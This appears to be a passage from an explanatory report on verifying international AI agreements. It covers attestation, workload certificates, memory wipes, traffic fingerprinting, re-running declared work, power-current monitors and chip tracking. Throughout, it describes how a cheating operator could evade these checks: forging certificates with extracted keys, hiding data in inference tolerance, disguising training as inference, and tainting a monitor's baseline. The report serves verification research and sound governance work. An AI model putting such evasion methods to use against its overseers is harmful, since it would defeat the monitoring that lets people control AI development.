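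A regulator could try to make missing proofs suspicious by requiring a proof for every reply. The regulator would keep a list of commitments to approved models, and any reply without a proof that matches the list would be a violation. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists helping regulators who allow only approved models as a possible use of FlashProve. Anthropic's announcement also suggested that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

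This could work well for a public service, because customers see the replies and can complain. The provider would not have to prove every reply. If the regulator chose 1% of replies after the provider had sent them, then with the 72-fold overhead, the proofs would take about 0.7 times the GPU time of processing all the prompts. Internal use is harder to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests requiring approval even for AI systems that a company deploys only internally. But when a company's own staff query an unapproved model, nobody outside the company receives the reply, so no outsider can notice that it has no proof.

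Proofs about training have the same limit. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed proving how much computing a training run used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a workshop on AI verification. A developer could use such a proof to show that a declared run stayed below a legal threshold, but not that it was the only run.

### Attestation and workload certificates

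Attestation is evidence about a machine instead of a reply. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in protected hardware, describes it as measuring a machine's initial state at launch. A typical design has four steps:

1. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it is about to run.
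3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The fresh number prevents the Prover from replaying an old signature.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already examined.

A measurement at launch may not cover model weights that the program loads later. Tinfoil therefore publishes a commitment to the weights and ties it to the server, so clients can check on each request that the server is using those weights.

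Attestation can rule out some second copies of a model. Anthropic describes tools that make encrypted data readable only within servers that can be shown to be trustworthy. If a developer sends its encrypted weights to a foreign data center and releases the key only to such servers, the data center's operator cannot run the model elsewhere without breaking the protection. But this does not restrain the developer, which is usually the party under suspicion in AI verification and may have kept an unencrypted copy of the model it trained.

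A Verifier needs more than a signature at launch to know what a chip has been doing over weeks or months. Baker and colleagues propose that chips log traces of their activities for confidential analysis. A chip could sign these logs as workload certificates, each recording the code, model and data it used during a given period.

A Prover could withhold the certificates that show forbidden work. To make such gaps detectable, the chip could number its certificates, include in each a hash of the previous one, and sign a record of its idle time. If the Verifier received certificates 1 to 30 and 32 to 57, it would know that number 31 was missing. If it received all 57 and the periods they covered added up to 24 hours, the chip would have had no time for anything else that day. This would work only if the chip could not start without the logging software and the Prover could not turn back its clock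 or counter.

The certificates cover every hour of one chip's day, leaving no unrecorded time in which the chip could do undeclared work. The Verifier still has to understand what the recorded programs do, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem because a Prover may disguise its code.

The Verifier learns nothing about a 1,001st chip from complete logs for 1,000 others. Chips that run only licensed work would reduce this problem, but older chips without that restriction would keep running. The Verifier needs a trustworthy list of chips before it can use their certificates to conclude anything about a country.

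### How hardware security can fail

Most security hardware protects data against hackers or other customers of a shared machine. In AI verification, the attacker may be the machine's owner, who could have years to take it apart in a private laboratory.

Attacks through software are also possible. Researchers have corrupted the memory of an Nvidia GPU with a technique called Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that the contents of neighboring cells change. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that Nvidia responded by recommending that customers turn on error correction. A Prover who wants to break the security of its own chips would ignore that advice, so the Verifier would have to require the chip to attest that error correction is on.

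The most direct attack is to extract a chip's signing key. If a Prover extracted the keys of 500 chips in a cluster of 10,000, it could use an ordinary laptop to sign false certificates that those chips were idle while they worked on a secret project. The Verifier would see 10,000 complete logs. To forge certificates for all 10,000 chips, a Prover would need either every key or the help of the manufacturer, which vouches for the keys.

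Song observes that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. This creates a further problem between rival states, because a Chinese inspector may be unwilling to rely on an American company's keys, or an American inspector on a Chinese chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of this approach. They add that insecure chips may need replacing, so attestation may never cover part of the existing stock. They therefore also propose attaching separate devices to the chips, which both sides could inspect.

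### Absence from a committed list

Cryptography can prove that an item is not on a list. Suppose a Prover must declare its chips by serial number, and it has chips 3, 8 and 15. It sorts the numbers in ascending order and publishes a commitment to the list. To show that chip 10 is not on the list, the Prover reveals that 8 is in second place and 15 is in third. Chip 10 would have to be listed between them, so it cannot be on the list. The Prover does not have to reveal that the list also contains 3.

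The commitment is usually a Merkle tree, in which hashes are combined in pairs until only one is left. Let *H* be the hash function. The Prover computes:

- *a* = *H*(1, 3), *b* = *H*(2, 8), *c* = *H*(3, 15) and *d* = *H*(4, end), one hash for each place and its content
- *e* = *H*(*a*, *b*) and *f* = *H*(*c*, *d*)
- *r* = *H*(*e*, *f*), which it publishes

To prove that 8 is in second place, the Prover sends 8, *a* and *f*. The Verifier computes *b* from 8, *e* from *a* and *b*, and *r* from *e* and *f*, then compares *r* with the published value. For 15 in third place, the Prover sends 15, *d* and *e*. A different number in either place would produce a different *r*. Even in a list of a million entries, proving one place takes only about 20 hashes.

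The proof fails if the list is not in order. A dishonest Prover could commit to the list 3, 8, 15, 10. Because 8 and 15 are still neighbors, chip 10 would seem to be absent. The Verifier therefore needs proof that the whole list is in order. Alternatively, the tree can have a fixed place for every possible serial number. Chip 10 could then appear only in place 10, which the Prover would open to show that it is empty.

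A valid proof shows that the Prover did not declare chip 10, but not whether the Prover owns it, because a Prover hiding the chip would produce the same proof. The proof becomes useful if an inspector finds chip 10, for example in a warehouse. The Prover can't then claim to have declared it all along, because the commitment fixed the list before the inspection, so the discovery can serve as evidence of a violation.

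### One list for every verifier

A Prover could also commit to two lists. It might show the inspectors a list without chip 10 and show the manufacturer, which services only declared chips, a list that includes it. Each list would have a valid commitment, and neither party would notice anything wrong unless they compared the two values of *r*.

Transparency logs address this problem. A log is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. The operator regularly signs and publishes the latest *r*, and can prove that each new version contains the old one unchanged. Independent witnesses collect and compare the signed values. If they find two different values for the same version of the log, the operator's signatures prove that it showed different lists to different people.

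The best-known logs record the certificates that identify websites. If a criminal tricks a company that issues certificates into giving them one for a bank's website, the bank can discover it in the log. Unlogged certificates may exist, but the logs are useful for finding unauthorized ones because major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging.

A hidden AI model does not depend on outsiders' acceptance in this way, because the owner can run it on their own chips for their own staff. A log of AI models or training runs would therefore be complete only where someone refuses anything not listed in it. For example, cloud companies could refuse to run unregistered models, but a state with its own data center would not need those companies.

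### An exchange's reserves and its debts

Many cryptocurrency exchanges began publishing proofs of reserves after the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. An exchange shows that it controls its coins by signing a message with their keys. It can also commit to a list of what it owes each customer, and each customer can check that the list includes their correct balance.

Suppose an exchange controls 1,000 coins and its list shows that it owes customers 900. It looks solvent. If it has also borrowed 300 coins from another company and left the loan off the list, it owes 1,200 and cannot pay everyone, even though every signature and hash in its proof is correct. The exchange can prove that it has the coins (though it may have borrowed them for the day), but it cannot prove in the same way that it has no other debts.

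Customers can detect some omissions. If the exchange leaves out *m* customers and each checks the list with probability *v*, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With *v* = 1%, the chance is 63% for 100 missing customers and 99% for 500. It is only 1% for a single missing customer, and zero if that customer colludes with the exchange, so the exchange would do better to hide one large debt than many small ones.

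AI chips resemble the exchange's debts more than its coins, because a cheating Prover wants to report too few of them. Companies that sold the chips could check that the buyer has declared every shipment, much as the exchange's customers check its debts. The sellers' checks would be more reliable than the customers' if the law required them, but a supplier controlled by the Prover would not report undeclared chips, just as the friendly creditor would not report a missing debt.

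### Filling a device's memory

The methods described so far all let the Prover decide what to show. A proof of secure erasure instead leaves a device no room to store anything else. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes protocols in which a verifier instructs a device to erase its memory and send a proof that it has done so. These protocols were originally meant to remove malware from cheap internet-connected devices without special hardware.

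Suppose the device has *M* bits of memory. The Verifier sends *M* random bits and later asks for them back. If the device secretly keeps *s* bits of other data, it has room for only *M* − *s* of the random bits and must guess the rest, which succeeds with probability at most 2<sup>−*s*</sup>. A device that kept even 100 bits of other data, far less than a sentence of text, would almost certainly answer wrongly.

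The numbers that fill the device's memory must be truly random, or at least come from a secret that only the Verifier knows. Otherwise the device could store a short formula and regenerate them when asked. To save time, the Verifier may ask for a hash of the memory's contents instead of the full contents, but it must choose the hash function's key after the memory is full. If the device knew the key beforehand, it could compute the hash as the numbers arrived and store only the hash.

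*Memory Wipes* describes the engineering firm Amodo's attempt to wipe the memory of a tray of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo wants a wipe to take minutes and to work without the Verifier having to trust the Prover's hardware. One difficulty is that modern devices do not give software direct access to their physical memory, so a program cannot simply write to every cell. Amodo concedes that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

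How much an incomplete memory wipe matters depends on what the Prover wants to hide. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so if 1% were left unwiped on each of eight chips, a total of about 11 GB would remain. At four bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 200 GB and would not fit, but those of a 20-billion-parameter model would. An encryption key or a short message would fit in almost any amount of unwiped memory.

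The time needed depends on how much other storage the server has. At an assumed 10 GB per second, filling the memory of eight H200s would take about two minutes. If the server also had 30 terabytes of solid-state drives, filling those at the same speed would take another 50 minutes. The Verifier might have the drives removed to save that time.

Erasing memory could be useful in AI verification because a training run has to keep its weights from one day to the next. If a cluster's memory is wiped every night and only approved data goes back in, a secret run loses its progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes memory wiping among its defenses against evasion. Its defenses also include re-running declared work on several different trusted machines, accounting for resources, physical monitoring and air-gapping (cutting a system off from outside networks).

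The wipe has to be combined with physical inspection because it rests on two assumptions that the protocol cannot check. The Verifier must know the device's full capacity, and the device must have no outside help. With a hidden drive, a Prover could pass the test and keep its weights. With a hidden cable, a second machine could store the random numbers and supply the answers. An employee could also copy the weights to a portable drive before the wipe and bring them back afterward. An inspector therefore has to open the server, count the drives, trace the cables and watch the door.

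### Why an exchange of messages cannot set an upper limit

After a successful wipe, the Verifier applies the subtraction described earlier to memory, subtracting the filled part from the total. A mathematical proof can establish only the size of the filled part. A device that returns *M* random bits proves that it has at least *M* bits of memory, but someone has to inspect the hardware to confirm that it has no more.

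The same difficulty arises with computing power. Suppose a state declares 80,000 chips, and the Verifier sets it a puzzle that takes 80,000 chips a full hour to solve. Solving it within the hour proves that the state has at least that much computing power. But a state with 100,000 chips could also solve it in time while using the other 20,000 for secret work. A harder puzzle wouldn't help, because the state could fail it deliberately and say it had too few chips. Puzzles therefore can't expose a Prover that understates its computing power, which is the Verifier's concern.

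No exchange of messages can by itself rule out a hidden data center, because a Prover that has one can run the protocol on its declared equipment and answer exactly as an honest Prover would. Cryptographic proofs can therefore exclude a second system only within a boundary established by physical means.

A proof can remove almost all remaining doubt within a boundary such as a server case whose drives and cables an inspector has checked, or the walls of a data center with a guard at every exit. For a whole country, the Verifier would need a count of the chips that entered it, and could not correct an error in that count even with perfect logs from every declared chip.

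## Accounting for all computing inside known data centers

In a known data center, inspectors can count the chips, and each chip can do only so much work in a day, so the total amount of computing has an upper limit. In compute accounting, the Verifier measures this limit in chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and subtracts the declared chip-hours that it has checked. The difference is called the unaccounted remainder.

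An idle data center would have no computing to account for, but its owner will want to keep serving customers. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification*, an online essay, considers letting owners run AI models from an approved list. The Verifier then has to worry that owners are secretly training more powerful models on the same chips.

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips. Over 30 days they could run for 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours. If the Verifier can confirm 94% of this, about 4.3 million chip-hours remain unconfirmed. The Prover could use that much by running 6,000 chips on a secret job all month, or all 100,000 chips for about 43 hours, so the Verifier needs to know when the unconfirmed hours occurred as well as how many there were.

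Even an honest Prover will have a remainder, because no measurement is perfect. The size of the remainder depends on the number of chips as well as the percentage of work unaccounted for. At a company with a million chips, a 6% remainder equals the output of 60,000 chips. To keep the remainder below the output of 1,000 chips, a Verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the work at the 100,000-chip site and more than 99.9% at the million-chip company.

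"Compute accounting" can also mean adding up the computing used to develop one model, to decide whether a legal threshold applies. Casper, Bailey and Schreier use the term this way in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. Ambiguous rules for this sum leave loopholes. One is "compute structuring", in which a developer splits or modifies its work to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist examine this practice in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. If a rule applies from 10<sup>25</sup> operations upward, a developer could split the work into ten jobs of 10<sup>24</sup>, each below the threshold. An account of the whole site would at least show all ten jobs, and the Verifier could then ask whether they belong together.

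### Counting the possible work

The total has to include idle chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list spare chips kept ready to replace broken ones, equipment that is down, and new racks that have not started work. The Verifier cannot take the Prover's word for what a chip ran or whether it was idle, so hours reported as idle belong in the remainder until somebody confirms that the chips were idle.

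Most large companies own several types of chip, so the Verifier has to convert them into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. An error in the conversion can make the total wrong even when every chip is counted. For example, if a company has 10,000 newer chips and the agreed conversion counts each as two H100s, but each can do the work of 2.5 H100s on the secret job, the total is short by 5,000 H100-equivalents.

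A declared job can also fill an hour in the log without using the chip's full capacity. If a chip that could generate 2,000 tokens per second produced only 1,500, a quarter of its capacity may have gone to something else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the MIRI working paper, proposes to simulate how much memory and computing the declared work should occupy and compare this with the tokens or training steps that the hardware produced. The proposal is still a sketch, and the paper refers to work by others that is not yet published.

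Undeclared chips inside the building would make the total wrong from the start. A power meter on the building's supply could help find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has 100,000 declared chips and each uses at most 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site should never draw more than 140 megawatts, and a reading of 150 would leave enough unexplained power for about 7,000 more chips. A reading of 140 would not rule out undeclared chips, because the declared ones rarely all run at full power and undeclared ones could use the spare power.

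### Recording the traffic

Undeclared work is of little use to the Prover if its results never leave the building. The fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues designed is meant to stop them from leaving unnoticed by wire. It sits on the connection between the data center and the outside world, and treats outgoing traffic as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that the sender could choose freely, since a Prover could use them to carry a hidden message. The replacement values are random, and both sides contribute to them, so neither can control them.
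2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends the Verifier only this hash.
4. The Prover keeps the contents. For the records that the Verifier picks, it supplies them to a secure facility, which compares them with the declared work.

Each side can use an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, to watch what the other's equipment sends. The Prover uses one to confirm that only hashes reach the Verifier. Both sides can inspect a piece of glass much more easily than a chip, so they do not need a processor that both trust, and the design avoids attestation's dependence on the manufacturer's keys.

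If declared work explains every outgoing byte, no results of undeclared work can have left through the monitored wires, but the undeclared work may still have happened. A Prover could train a secret model inside the data center, query it there and send out only the answers, which might be very short. Cankaya and colleagues recognize this risk and call for separate checks on how busy the chips are. Their design also does not limit hidden messages going into the data center.

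Some information can still get out through the AI model's replies. Running the same request twice may give slightly different results because of rounding, so the Verifier has to tolerate small differences. A Prover can use this tolerance to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, that comes to 40 million bits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the Prover controls every reply. They estimate that a Prover who disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

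The paper presents a design and a feasibility estimate, but nobody has yet validated the complete device in hardware. A Python simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues point to earlier devices that did similar filtering at that speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that data can leave only through the monitored wires, so somebody else has to rule out radio transmitters, signals on the power line and employees with portable drives.

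### Re-running the declared work

A hash shows that the Prover has not changed a record since the device captured it. The record could still be a false description of what the chips did. To check it, the Verifier can have the computation rerun on machines it trusts and compare the results.

For years the main obstacle was that repeated computations did not give exactly the same results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes an auditor who repeats a training run for a client and finds that different types of GPU give slightly different answers. Its remedy includes training at higher precision. The MIRI paper proposes that the Prover instead log everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests a chip processed together). Only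 the batch size, a single number, changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, software can imitate the original chip's arithmetic on other hardware. The author's proof-of-concept program has done this for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is not yet efficient.

How much a Prover can hide within an error tolerance depends on what the Verifier compares. In the discussion around *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, one side claims that if re-running has a normal error of 1%, an undeclared model could generate 1% of a server's output without raising suspicion. The other side answers that the 1% applies to the tokens within each reply. An honest reply of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten mismatches, and a reply from a different model would contain far more, so a Verifier who counts mismatches reply by reply would notice it. This answer seems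 right for replies generated entirely by another model. A Prover could still try to change only a few useful tokens in each reply, but the Verifier can also measure how improbable each changed token was, which leaves little room for this.

The Verifier needs to re-run only a small sample, whose size does not depend on the size of the data center. The first two columns of the table come from the MIRI paper. The other two apply those figures to the site with 72 million chip-hours, on the assumption that every record covers the same number of chip-hours.

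| Records checked, all correct | Largest false share, with 95% confidence | Chip-hours | Chips running all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2.1 million | 2,950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 710,000 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 216,000 | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 72,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 21,600 | 30 |

Records differ in size, and a single training run may use as much computing as millions of chatbot replies. If the Verifier picked records with equal probability, it would almost never pick the training run. It should therefore pick each record with probability proportional to its chip-hours, or divide long jobs into short pieces.

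The table also covers only work that the Prover has recorded. If the Prover logs nothing for 6% of the chip-hours, the Verifier learns nothing about that 6% from 10,000 correct records. The Verifier needs some way to tell what a chip was doing when its owner claims it was idle.

### Measuring the power supply

A GPU can report its own power use, temperature and clock speed. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that Rahman and Tajdari showed that readings taken once per second are enough to detect the training of a language model if the operator is honest. But the operator's own software collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old readings from permitted work while a hidden job runs.

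Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured the current from outside. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable, onto the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. Training leaves a recognizable pattern in the current. In each training step, the chip runs the model forward, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, so it draws less power and the current dips. Inference only runs the model forward, without the backward pass or the update.

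Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity, including an idle chip. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. When they trained the classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases out of four.

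The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to part of a model into long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised this to at least 98%. Because the rule was designed with this disguise in mind, the higher figure is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has tried yet.

The four disguise methods also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. A Prover that had to use them to hide training on 6,000 unaccounted-for chips would get only as much useful work as about 1,800 to 4,300 chips would normally do.

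Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trains the monitor only on permitted work. The operator declares its work, the Verifier records the chip's current during that work, and the monitor later raises an alarm if the current doesn't fit the recording. The Verifier therefore doesn't need examples of forbidden work or possible disguises, which a Prover would avoid supplying.

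Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a GPU that was idle, training or running inference. Only idling and inference counted as permitted. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In another test, the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

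A rate calculated from one false alarm is uncertain, but if it held for every chip, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, more than inspectors could follow up. They could instead look for alarms that occur together, since a secret job on 6,000 chips should set off thousands within seconds, compared with about nine false alarms in any three seconds. This works only if false alarms are spread out over time, and a software update on every chip might trigger them all at once.

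The monitor depends on a complete and accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording is incomplete, the monitor raises false alarms that the Verifier would notice. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the Verifier is making the recording, the recording will include training as permitted work. The monitor can then miss hidden training later and still raise no alarm on declared work, so the Verifier may not notice the problem.

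The Verifier could guard against this by doing the recording itself, on a machine whose memory it has wiped and whose software it has installed. It could also occasionally run several known training jobs to check whether the monitor reports them.

A Verifier could put coils on only a random sample of chips. If a secret job used 6,000 of 100,000 chips, the chance that 100 randomly placed coils would all miss it is 0.94<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.2%. The Prover must not know which chips have coils, or it will run the secret job on other chips. To hide the coils, the Verifier could install identical sealed boxes on every chip and put a coil in only some of them.

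Both studies test whether a chip is training, not which model it trains. If the rule allows some training, such a monitor may have trouble telling a secret run from an approved one. Physical signals can reveal more: Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks. Re-running can also tell two training runs apart, if there is a record to re-run.

### A design for rival governments

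The MIRI paper, which Cankaya also wrote, combines several of these methods for the hardest case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to deceive a rival government. Its main rule is to capture everything and check random samples afterwards. Network devices record the traffic, and guards, cameras and sensors monitor the building. The paper treats memory tests as optional.

The checks take place in a sealed room inside the Prover's data center, so confidential data never leaves the site. The room contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster receives the same records, re-runs the work and checks whether it complied with the rules. Equipment at the room's output compares the clusters' findings and releases a result only if they agree. If the clusters find no violations,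 the result may be only the hashes of the records they checked.

To re-run large models quickly, each party needs powerful AI chips, which are too complex to inspect fully. The paper's solution is to give the chip the inputs of a computation but not the result that the Prover claimed. A much simpler device, which its owner can trust, then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. A corrupted chip could not fake a match because it would not have the claimed result.

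The design handles three kinds of failure differently. A Prover who cannot produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the Prover produces the data but the second run gives a different result, the cause may be a false record or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. If the three clusters disagree, no result leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The paper recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines until less than a few thousand bits per second can escape, rather than trying to block every possible leak. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the building. The standard must be much stricter for the sealed room, because the Verifier's own machines handle the Prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

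A Prover that wants to cheat secretly is at a disadvantage, because a single discovery would expose it. The records also remain available, so better software may later detect cheating that was missed at first. But a Prover can build a copy of the whole system and practice against it in private until an attack works reliably.

Frequent false alarms would weaken the deterrent, because a Prover could dismiss evidence of a real violation as one more fault. If the Verifier instead treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The paper therefore calls for both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, but leaves the procedure open. Its plan to have AI inspectors judge whether a recorded use was forbidden may add to the problem. A reader of the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, expects such inspectors to raise so many false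 alarms that a cheating Prover could persuade the Verifier to ignore them. A fixed list of approved models would be easier to enforce, because checking a model against the list takes little judgment.

The design uses existing chips and mostly ordinary components. It is meant to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. These are targets in a working draft, and the author describes its analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

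### Accounts that companies publish

Dean and Larsen propose a reporting system that AI companies could begin much sooner. A company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, recording who ran each job, when, and on which type of chip. For inference, it would also record which model was used. The company would then sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

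The accounting is meant to show whether a company has slowed its AI development by moving computing to other uses. The main category is therefore "capabilities" research, which includes training stronger models, generating data for them and testing better algorithms. In an example of a company that has not slowed down, this research uses 64% of the computing, serving customers uses 19% and 7% is idle. In an example of a company that has slowed down, research uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%.

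Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure, but this is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measurement. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computing, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, almost a third more than it reports.

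Some of the error comes from how work is labeled rather than from missing hours. An experiment to make a model safer may also make it more capable, and a company can file it under whichever label it prefers. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

They also want each report to describe a random sample of the projects that the company put in the other category, for example 30 of them, chosen in proportion to their computing. If 10% of that category's computing were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including a mislabeled project. If only 2% were mislabeled, the chance would be 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled.

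The MIRI paper expects that checking only totals, such as the number of training operations or the ratio of training to inference, would be too coarse to stop covert AI development. This is a strong objection when the rule bans unapproved models, because a forbidden model and an approved one can use the same number of GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen's totals are better suited to a rule about how much computing goes to research, and an auditor could test the individual log entries behind them.

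A false report should also carry a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks required by California's law SB 53, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real liability. They expect executives who are liable for the figures to check their staff more carefully. These checks could expose a conspiracy that the company's leaders don't know about, but not one that they run.

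### Where the traffic goes

If all these methods work perfectly and the remainder at a site is zero, the Verifier knows what every chip there did but may not know who received the replies. A recording shows what a reply contained, and re-running the computation shows that an approved model produced it. The reply may still have gone to either a paying customer or a second data center that the Prover never declared.

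The second site could use such replies to train its own model, even if the monitored site did only permitted work. *Notes on software-based compute usage verification* mentions this as a reason even approved inference may not be safe, since large amounts of it might yield very good training data. At the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 200,000 chips would generate about 35 trillion tokens a day, so even a small part of the traffic would make a large data set.

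A Prover may also use chips that belong to somebody else. This is one of the loopholes that worry Dean and Larsen most, because a company can exploit it without lying outright. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 about a fifth of China's AI computing came from chips in other countries that Chinese companies used remotely. A Verifier who accounted for every chip-hour in China's data centers would have missed all this remote computing.

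Another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building would give the Prover 14.4 million more chip-hours every month, and the account of the first building would still balance.

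## Counting AI chips from factory to destruction

Those 20,000 chips must have come from a factory. If the Verifier knows how many AI chips every factory has made and can track each one, it can tell that 20,000 are missing even if it never finds the building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on detecting secret data centers. Covert data centers may be hard to detect, and better methods of distributed training will let many small sites work together, so there may be no large site to find. The paper proposes locating every chip once and then monitoring it.

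Tracking AI chips requires a chain of custody, a record of where each chip was and who held it from manufacture to destruction. At each handover, the sender and the receiver could both sign for the serial numbers of the chips transferred. If a server maker signs for 10,000 chips and its customers sign for only 9,400, inspectors know which 600 chips are missing and who had them last.

### The narrow points of the supply chain

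A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip. A specialized factory prints many copies of the design on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the bare pieces of silicon. Other plants package the dies with fast memory before the chips go to server makers.

Few companies can do the hardest jobs in making AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post, lists Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC (Taiwan), Intel (United States) and SMIC (China) as manufacturers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

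Chips are also scarce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that AI companies want to expand faster than their suppliers can deliver, and that chip manufacturing is becoming the limit. Scarcity makes it harder for an existing factory to produce 100,000 extra chips unnoticed, because customers are waiting for that capacity, but it also makes smuggling more profitable.

Proportions given in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that about 2 million of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents, or 9%, were in China at the end of 2025. Chinese factories made only some of these. US officials estimated that Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the AI company DeepSeek found Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rate,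 200,000 chips would do the work of 120,000 H100s, or about half a percent of the world total.

But a foreign Verifier knows less about these chips than about Nvidia's. If Huawei had really made 300,000, the Verifier would have failed to count the equivalent of 60,000 H100s, enough for 12 clusters of 5,000 each. Without inspectors in Chinese factories, it would have to rely on outside estimates.

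### The production balance

For the whole world, the calculation is:

hidden chips = produced − declared − destroyed

For a single country, the Verifier adds imports and subtracts exports. Suppose factories have produced 10 million chips, owners have declared 9.7 million, and 250,000 have been crushed. That leaves 50,000 chips that somebody may be hiding, though any of the three figures can be wrong.

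The number of working chips a factory produces depends on its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 100,000 wafers with 60 dies each and reports a yield of 60%, or 3.6 million working chips. If the true yield is 62%, the factory has made 120,000 chips that it did not report. Inspectors could test the rejected dies, or check the reported figure against purchases of memory, since each chip needs its own memory stacks.

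The Verifier can also estimate chip production from financial data. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of databases, includes one on chip sales, last updated in November 2026, that draws on financial reports and company disclosures. This is useful for checking companies that publish accounts, but a secret state factory would not publish any.

Inspectors need to know who received a factory's chips as well as how many it made. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that large numbers of cutting-edge dies were made directly for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of US rules. If a factory records such dies under the name of a front company, its count will be correct, but inspectors will look for the chips in the wrong place.

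A Prover could easily fake destruction by reporting that 100,000 old chips had burned out and moving them to a secret site. The Verifier should therefore check each chip's identity and watch it being crushed. This evidence may not exist for chips scrapped before the agreement, so a cautious Verifier would count them as possibly hidden.

Measuring chips in H100-equivalents can understate their capacity for inference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, but warns that memory and software also affect what a chip can do. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, which is similar to the H100 apart from its memory. Yet IFP reports that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. So 100,000 hidden H20s would count as fewer than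 17,000 H100-equivalents, but could serve as many users as 120,000 H100s. A balance that covers several types of chip should therefore count each type separately.

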